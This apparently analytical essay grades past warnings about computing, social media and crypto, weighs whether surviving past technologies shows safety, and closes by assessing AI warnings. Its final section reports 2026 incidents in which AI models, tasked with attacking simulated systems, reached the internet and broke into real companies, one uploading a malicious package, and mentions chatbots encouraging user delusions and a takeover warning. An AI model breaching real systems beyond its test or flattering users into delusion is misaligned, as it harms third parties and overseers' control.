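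The National Research Council committee was less accurate about terrorism when it suggested that a future terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". States and criminals have caused most of the damage from cyberattacks, and no terrorist cyberattack has yet done as much damage as a large bomb.

Some warnings went much further. In 1995 Ronald Gove, who worked for a defence contractor, said that America faced an "electronic Pearl Harbor" (quoted by Elon University). Members of the hacker group L0pht told the U.S. Senate in 1998 that a few skilled people could shut down communications and utilities. Some of the supporting evidence was poor. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an FBI journal that reported April Fool's jokes as real attacks, such as one in which hackers rerouted White House calls to a university for mime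 artists. Hackers did cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours. No attack has yet crippled a country, so Gove's warning has not come true, though he gave no deadline.

As with electricity, warnings that technology would destroy jobs were right about some trades but wrong about work as a whole. In *The End of Work* (1995), the writer Jeremy Rifkin expected information technology to leave the world with very few workers. American unemployment fell over the next five years, but some trades suffered badly. American newspapers, for example, cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020.

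### Magid and the dangers to children

Larry Magid, a journalist who has written about technology since the 1980s, reviews his own record in *They Built What?!* (2024). He recalls that his first book on connected computers, published in 1984, contained nothing about safety, security or privacy. His 1994 guide, *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, concentrated on dangers that proved rare and left out cyberbullying, mental health and obsessive use. His other 1994 book did not mention disinformation or hostile governments.

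People feared that strangers would use the internet to meet children for sex. This fear peaked between 2004 and 2007, when the television programme *To Catch a Predator* aired. Magid writes in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* (2024) that cases leading to physical contact were, and still are, relatively rare. But between October 2021 and March 2023, American investigators received more than 13,000 reports of criminals using sexual images to extort money from minors, and at least 20 victims killed themselves. The early warnings were therefore partly right, since strangers did become a danger to children online, though usually without meeting them.

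Magid also shows that people can exaggerate a danger they had earlier missed. Once cyberbullying became well known, some claimed that 85 percent of young people had experienced it, although most surveys at the time put the figure below 10 percent. A parent whose child had suffered terribly was angry with Magid for giving the lower figure, but he distinguishes how severe a harm is from how common it is.

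### Social media and adolescent health

Researchers began to worry about the internet's effect on mental health before social media existed. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people who used the internet more during their first year or two online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up, most of the effect had gone.

The best-known warning came in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge wrote that young Americans were on the brink of the worst mental-health crisis in decades and blamed much of it on their phones. Depression among American teenagers had been rising since about 2012, as smartphones and social media spread. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in those years.

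Studies disagree about the cause. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. A minority could still be seriously harmed even if the average association is small. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

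Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided that problem by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges. They compared students who had Facebook with similar students who did not have it yet, and found that mental health worsened where it arrived. This is better evidence of causation, but it concerns college students and a much simpler website than today's. In late 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population.

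In 2026 it was still unclear how much social media had harmed teenagers' mental health. There is good evidence that particular experiences online, such as bullying and extortion, harm some teenagers, but much weaker evidence that social media caused most of the rise in depression. The share of American adolescents who had major depression in the past year also fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, although social media remained popular.

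We can't yet tell whether Twenge's warning is right. In most experiments, individuals give up social media while their friends keep using it, so the results can't show what would happen if everyone stopped. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, which began in December 2025, may provide better evidence. Orben and researchers in Bradford, England, have also planned a trial in which whole school year groups cut back together.

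### Fraud, failed exchanges and price crashes

The most accurate crypto warnings were about theft and fraud. In December 2013 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, told consumers that they could lose their money if an exchange failed or thieves emptied their digital wallets, and that no special rules would protect them. Two months later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy and reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing.

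The same thing happened on a larger scale in November 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Fraud against individuals has become even more costly. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, and $11.4 billion of that involved cryptocurrency, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Only 18 percent of complaints involved crypto, but the average loss in those was about $63,000, compared with $11,500 in the rest. Crypto didn't cause all of these losses, because some of the criminals would have asked for a bank transfer if crypto hadn't existed.

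In 2021 the law professor Ryan Clements argued in *Built to Fail* that algorithmic stablecoins were inherently fragile, and the weakness he identified caused the largest one, TerraUSD, to collapse the next year. Algorithmic stablecoins are tokens meant to stay at one dollar without a full reserve of dollars behind them. Holders could exchange each TerraUSD token for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna, but this worked only while people wanted Luna. In May 2022 holders rushed to exchange their tokens, the system created vast amounts of Luna to pay them, and both coins became almost worthless within days.

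Warnings that bitcoin's price would fall steeply were right. The price dropped from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to about $3,200 a year later, and from about $69,000 in November 2021 to under $16,000 a year after that. But predictions that bitcoin would become nearly worthless have failed. In December 2013 Mark Williams, who taught finance at Boston University, said it would trade below $10 by the middle of 2014, but at the end of June 2014 it was above $600.

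### The wider financial system

In February 2022 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned that crypto could grow large enough to threaten global financial stability. Crypto assets lost about $2 trillion in value between November 2021 and the end of 2022, but most of the damage stayed among crypto companies and their customers. Two American banks with many crypto clients, Silvergate and Signature, closed in March 2023, though rising interest rates and poor management also contributed.

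This doesn't prove the board wrong, because it warned about what might happen if crypto kept growing and became more closely tied to banks. Regulators also discouraged banks from holding crypto, which may have kept the losses from spreading. The ties have since become stronger, and companies that issue stablecoins now hold more than $100 billion of US government debt, which they might have to sell quickly if customers all wanted their money back. So far, we can't tell whether the warning was right.

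### Bitcoin's use of energy

On December 11, 2017, *Newsweek* ran the headline "Bitcoin Mining On Track To Consume All Of The World's Energy By 2020". In mining, computers compete to add transactions to bitcoin's ledger and earn new coins. *In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today* (Jezard, 2017), a World Economic Forum article, bases the prediction on mining's electricity use, which was reportedly growing by 25 percent a month. The article put the starting figure at 33 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about as much as Denmark used.

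The arithmetic behind the *Newsweek* claim was correct. The world used about 22,000 TWh of electricity a year, and mining's 33 TWh, growing by 25 percent a month, would have passed that total in about May 2020. But mining used only about 70 TWh in 2020, or 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, according to the University of Cambridge. In 2025 Cambridge raised its estimate of annual use to 138 TWh, still about half a percent. These are estimates, since nobody meters the whole network, but no plausible error is large enough to make the claim true.

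People could already have seen the mistake in 2017. Miners then received about 657,000 new bitcoins a year, worth roughly $10.5 billion at $16,000 each. If they had spent every dollar of that on electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, they could have bought 210 TWh, about 1 percent of world use. For miners to buy all the world's electricity at that rate, the price of a bitcoin would have had to reach about $1.7 million. The number of new coins was due to halve in 2020, which would have doubled the price required.

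ThinkProgress rejected the headline within months, and the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, called it an invalid extrapolation from figures that were little better than guesses. He had seen a similar claim about the internet in 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. By 2010 American data centres used about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

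In October 2018 *Nature Climate Change* published a more careful version of the warning, *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C*, by Camilo Mora and colleagues. They estimated that bitcoin emitted 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2017. They then assumed that people would adopt bitcoin as they had adopted other popular technologies, such as credit cards, until it handled the world's cashless payments. On that assumption, warming could pass 2°C in less than thirty years.

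Eric Masanet and colleagues published a rebuttal in the same journal in 2019. They found that Mora's team had included old mining machines that cost more to run than they earned, and that removing them cut the 2017 figure by more than three quarters. They also objected to the assumption about growth. Emissions from mining depend mainly on what miners earn and where their electricity comes from, and hardly at all on the number of payments. In any case, bitcoin's own network can process only about seven payments a second, or 220 million a year, while people were making more than 300 billion cashless payments a year.

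Cambridge's 2025 study put bitcoin's emissions at about 40 million tonnes a year, roughly 0.1 percent of the world total. Warming the world by 2°C would take around a trillion more tonnes, which bitcoin would need 25,000 years to emit at that rate. The more modest warning, that mining uses as much electricity as a medium-sized country, was right. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had faced similar criticism and abandoned mining in 2022, which cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent.

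### Which warnings did best

| Type | Claim | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Attacks on computers will cause growing losses | National Research Council, 1991 | Right |
| Security | America faces an "electronic Pearl Harbor" | Gove, 1995 | Wrong so far |
| Security | Spam will destroy the network | An engineer, 1993–95 | Partly right: it overwhelmed email, but filters worked |
| Privacy | Employers, insurers and advertisers will get personal records | Nelkin, 1994 | Partly right: a law limited the use of genetic data |
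| Jobs | Information technology will leave few people with work | Rifkin, 1995 | Partly right: some trades shrank, but work as a whole did not |
| Children | Strangers will use the internet to harm children | Magid, 1994 | Partly right: usually without meeting them |
| Health | Phones are causing a mental-health crisis | Twenge, 2017 | Undecidable so far |
| Fraud | Customers of crypto exchanges could lose their money | European Banking Authority, 2013 | Right |
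| Finance | Algorithmic stablecoins are built to fail | Clements, 2021 | Right about the largest |
| Finance | Crypto could threaten global financial stability | Financial Stability Board, 2022 | Undecidable so far |
| Energy | The digital economy will use half of America's electricity | Huber and Mills, 1999 | Wrong |
| Energy | Bitcoin will use all the world's energy by 2020 | *Newsweek*, 2017 | Wrong |
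| Energy | Bitcoin alone could cause 2°C of warming | Mora and colleagues, 2018 | Wrong on present evidence |
| Failure | People won't shop or read the news online | Stoll, 1995 | Wrong |
| Failure | The internet will collapse in 1996 | Metcalfe, 1995 | Wrong |
| Failure | Bitcoin will fall below $10 by mid-2014 | Williams, 2013 | Wrong |
| Reassurance | Obscurity will protect people's privacy | Stoll, 1995 | Wrong |

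This list is also hand-picked, but its warnings of harm did much better than its predictions of failure. The most accurate warnings were about fraud and security, and they came from specialists who identified an existing weakness and explained how someone could exploit it. The energy warnings did worst because they extrapolated a trend and left out what would pay for the growth.

Researchers foresaw at least one of the worst harms, ransomware, in detail. In a 1992 paper, Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache described how a kidnapper could use untraceable digital cash to collect a ransom safely. Four years later, Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how a virus could encrypt a victim's files and hold them for ransom. Neither paper reached a wide audience. Criminals later combined the two ideas, and in 2023 ransomware victims paid more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency, according to the analysis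 firm Chainalysis.

Warnings about disinformation and teenagers' mental health are harder to find among the early predictions, perhaps because these problems depended on products that nobody had designed yet. The public also had no easy way to tell good warnings from bad ones. In 1995, for example, Stoll correctly called the internet "open turf for fraud" but also assured people that their privacy was safe.

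## Whether a past without catastrophe is evidence of safety

Most of the warnings graded so far were about harms a society could survive, but some people warn that AI could end civilisation or kill everyone. A common reply is that people have predicted this of many technologies and it has never happened.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes this case at length in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers did destroy cities, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared lasting fallout, mass famine, exhausted mines and nuclear winter. In his view, people each time showed that a disaster was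 possible in principle and then claimed that it would happen soon, and they usually lose interest after twenty or thirty years.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is weak. He contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with the 7 million deaths from COVID-19, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

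The list of failed apocalyptic predictions is shorter than people often suggest. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end the world, although some claim that people once expected this of everything from trains to electricity. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and since no such war has happened, the prediction has not failed. Lewis himself accepts that nuclear weapons could have caused an existential catastrophe. If he is right, at least one technology was dangerous even though no such catastrophe occurred. Landau-Taylor also grants that each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits.

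### Harms that people averted

Landau-Taylor counts ozone-destroying chemicals among the problems that industrial society solved, but it replaced them only after scientists had raised the alarm and governments had acted. A warning that prevents harm in this way can look false afterwards, because the harm never arrives.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

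Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 percent a year. That world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Measurements from that part of the atmosphere alone would have been reassuring for seventy years, until just before the collapse.

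A simulation can be wrong, but there is other evidence that the danger was real. In 1987, measurements from research aircraft over Antarctica showed that ozone was scarce where a chlorine compound from CFCs was plentiful. Part of the predicted harm also happened, and the ozone layer began to recover once the chemicals declined. A single year's ozone hole shows little about the recovery. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss in 2026 to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

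The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Some people feared that planes would crash, power grids would fail and missiles would launch themselves. Organisations spent $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, by Gartner's estimate. Very little went wrong on January 1.

The Y2K bug was real, because programmers could set a test machine's clock forward and watch software fail. Some errors escaped repair, and one led a laboratory in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had done much less repair work, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, and the economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that latecomers benefited from software that others had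 already paid to fix. Most likely, the repairs prevented many costly failures, but civilisation would not have collapsed without them.

The best way to tell an averted harm from a false alarm is to compare people who acted with people who didn't. We can do this for the Y2K bug but not for ozone depletion, because everyone shares one atmosphere. The evidence that ozone depletion was a real threat comes instead from a mechanism that scientists could measure and damage they could see.

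With both dangers, people could check their work before the worst happened, but they might not be able to with a danger from AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looked for cases where people started acting against a new kind of danger at least fifteen years ahead, with little feedback along the way. All the candidates it describes concern nuclear weapons. One is Leo Szilard's 1934 patent on the chain reaction, which he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep secret, though this did not stop anyone from building the bomb.

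### What survivors can learn from having survived

Nobody can look back on a technology that killed everyone. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes a similar point about cosmic disasters. Life on Earth has survived for nearly 4 billion years, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were.

Suppose ten technologies have appeared that might have killed everyone. Either all of them were safe, or each carried a 10 percent risk of extinction. Someone initially gives these two possibilities even odds, then learns that humanity survived all ten. The chance of surviving all ten was 100 percent if the technologies were safe and 0.9^10, or 35 percent, if they were dangerous. By Bayes's rule, the probability that they were dangerous falls from 50 percent to 0.35/1.35, or 26 percent.

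Someone who accepts Tegmark and Bostrom's point would object that anyone alive to check will find ten survivals, whether or not the technologies were dangerous. On this view, the record isn't evidence for either possibility, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

| Risk from each technology, if dangerous | Chance of surviving all ten | Probability of danger, if survival counts as evidence | Probability of danger, if it doesn't |
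|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence of safety. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. When she learns that life on Earth has survived for a very long time, she should conclude that fatal disasters there are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, so he should draw the same conclusion. Thomas holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what else they could have seen, so it doesn't matter that Jack could never have observed a fatal disaster in his past.

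A related argument concerns disasters that kill everyone only some of the time. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) models them using the chance that a disaster strikes and the chance that humans survive it. Suppose a disaster has a 50 percent chance of striking in each period, and humanity survives one disaster in ten. The chance of getting through a period is then 55 percent (50 percent without a disaster plus 5 percent with one). Survivors will therefore find disasters in only 1 of every 11 past periods, a rate 5.5 times lower than the true one.

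Thomas accepts this arithmetic but thinks it omits each world's chance of surviving. A world with a true disaster rate of 50 percent would have about a 6 in a million chance of lasting twenty periods, compared with 18 percent for a world with a true rate of 1 in 11. Survivors who find disasters in 1 period out of 11 should therefore believe the true rate is close to 1 in 11.

Thomas's argument is persuasive, although he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence. But even if he is right, past survival is limited evidence of safety. As the first row of the table shows, ten survivals are almost no evidence against a 1 percent risk per technology, which would be very high for a risk of killing everyone. The record also applies to AI only if AI resembles the ten earlier technologies.

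### Smaller disasters and near misses

Selection effects can hide extinctions, because no one is left to observe them, but they are much less able to hide catastrophes that leave survivors. If a technology had destroyed civilisation and left some people alive, their descendants would probably know about it. The absence of any such collapse is therefore evidence of safety, at least for technologies like those of the past.

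The LessWrong post *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* tests whether survivors underestimate danger by simulating 100,000 worlds, in which disasters kill anywhere from 2 percent of the population to all of it. Survivors did underestimate the danger, as the author expected, but the effect was surprisingly small except for extinction. When disasters could also do lasting damage to a world's growth, survivors judged the worst disasters short of extinction to be about half as likely as they were. The author warns that these results depend heavily on the simulation's settings.

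Near misses are informative too. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* notes that scientists know of few events, if any, that came close to killing all humans. If asteroids and supervolcanoes often caused extinctions, survivors should find more narrow escapes in their past. The commenter thinks the selection argument can mostly be defended, because people in a much more dangerous world might see a history like ours. But that would require most disasters to either kill everyone or come nowhere close.

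Nuclear weapons have a more worrying record. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone who counted only nuclear wars since 1945 would find none and miss this incident.

### Scientists who checked whether their own work could end the world

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* found only five fields in which experts had seriously asked this question. In two of them, physicists could calculate an answer.

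In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely. His colleagues calculated instead that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

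They later disagreed about how certain this had been. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the estimate was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

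Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. The lithium did react, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

The second case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. In 1999, a year before it opened, press reports suggested that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate. They were more concerned with "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Theory suggested that the collider would not make dangerous ones. The physicists also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying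 it. From this they derived upper limits on the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

A separate group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that with 6 billion people alive, a risk that size of killing everyone meant 120 expected deaths, and nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He proposed an acceptable risk of at most one in a quadrillion per year.

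Tegmark and Bostrom later allowed for selection by using evidence that doesn't depend on Earth having survived, such as the survival of other planets and very old stars. For disasters that would destroy those too, they used the fact that Earth formed fairly late in the universe's history, which would be unlikely if such disasters were frequent. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

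The collider therefore had a rare and huge reference class with the same cause as the feared disaster. AI has no natural counterpart. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limits don't cover dangers that only human technology creates, such as engineered microbes.

AI researchers also have no agreed method for calculating the risk, so nobody can yet give critics a calculation to check, as the physicists could. AI Impacts reports estimates from about 1 percent to near certainty. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, which is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. Palladium dismisses such surveys because nothing connects the numbers to the event. That is a good reason not to rely on 5 percent, but it applies equally to a much lower figure.

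The other two fields also lacked a calculation. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments. Astronomers have argued since about 2005 over whether to send messages to possible extraterrestrials, and they have not reached agreement.

### The record of warnings about AI

Critics who accuse people of crying wolf about AI, because companies keep releasing new models without a catastrophe, rarely cite a dated prediction that failed. The 2023 open letter that called for a pause set no date for a disaster. That year Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proven wrong before 2043. Some activists did look alarmist when they proposed strict limits on models no more powerful than ones already in harmless use, but asking for a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe.

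Landau-Taylor's better objection is that careful forecasters describe only what might happen, so events can never prove them wrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky refuses to give dates at all. It is therefore mostly unfounded to accuse them of failed predictions. It is fair to call them vague, although several narrower warnings were specific enough to be judged right or wrong.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Nothing serious followed. OpenAI was worried about deception rather than extinction, though people now cite the episode as an early doomsday scare. It was wrong about GPT-2, but later models did make such deception easy, and by 2024 the company NewsGuard had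 counted more than 1,000 news sites written largely by AI.

*Elections.* In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, citing AI and the many elections due. That month a fake recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But researchers found no sign that AI had changed the result of a major election that year, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the predicted manipulation had "not materialized". They add that other harms surprised most observers, including delusions that chatbots encourage by agreeing with users. They also call the predictions about technology in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that those about society were mostly wrong.

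In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that AI systems might cause unintended harm while carrying out a task. In 2026 this happened at several companies. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told Claude models to attack simulated computer systems, but a setup mistake gave the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe similar cases.

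These incidents don't show that a model wanted to escape, because people had told Claude to hack and had made the connection by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly carried on. These were informative near misses, and they support the 2016 warning.

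| Warning | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People will use GPT-2 for fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI, 2019 | Wrong about GPT-2, right about later models |
| AI-made falsehoods will undermine elections | World Economic Forum, 2024 | Mostly wrong so far |
| AI systems will do unintended damage while pursuing a task | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Right, though the known damage is small |
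| Machines will eventually take control | Alan Turing, 1951 | Undecidable so far |

Turing's warning that machines would take control is the most important one, and the years since ChatGPT's release are very weak evidence against it. AI systems too weak to take control will not do so, whether or not stronger ones would be dangerous. The evidence will become more informative if AI systems that could take control operate for many years without trying to.
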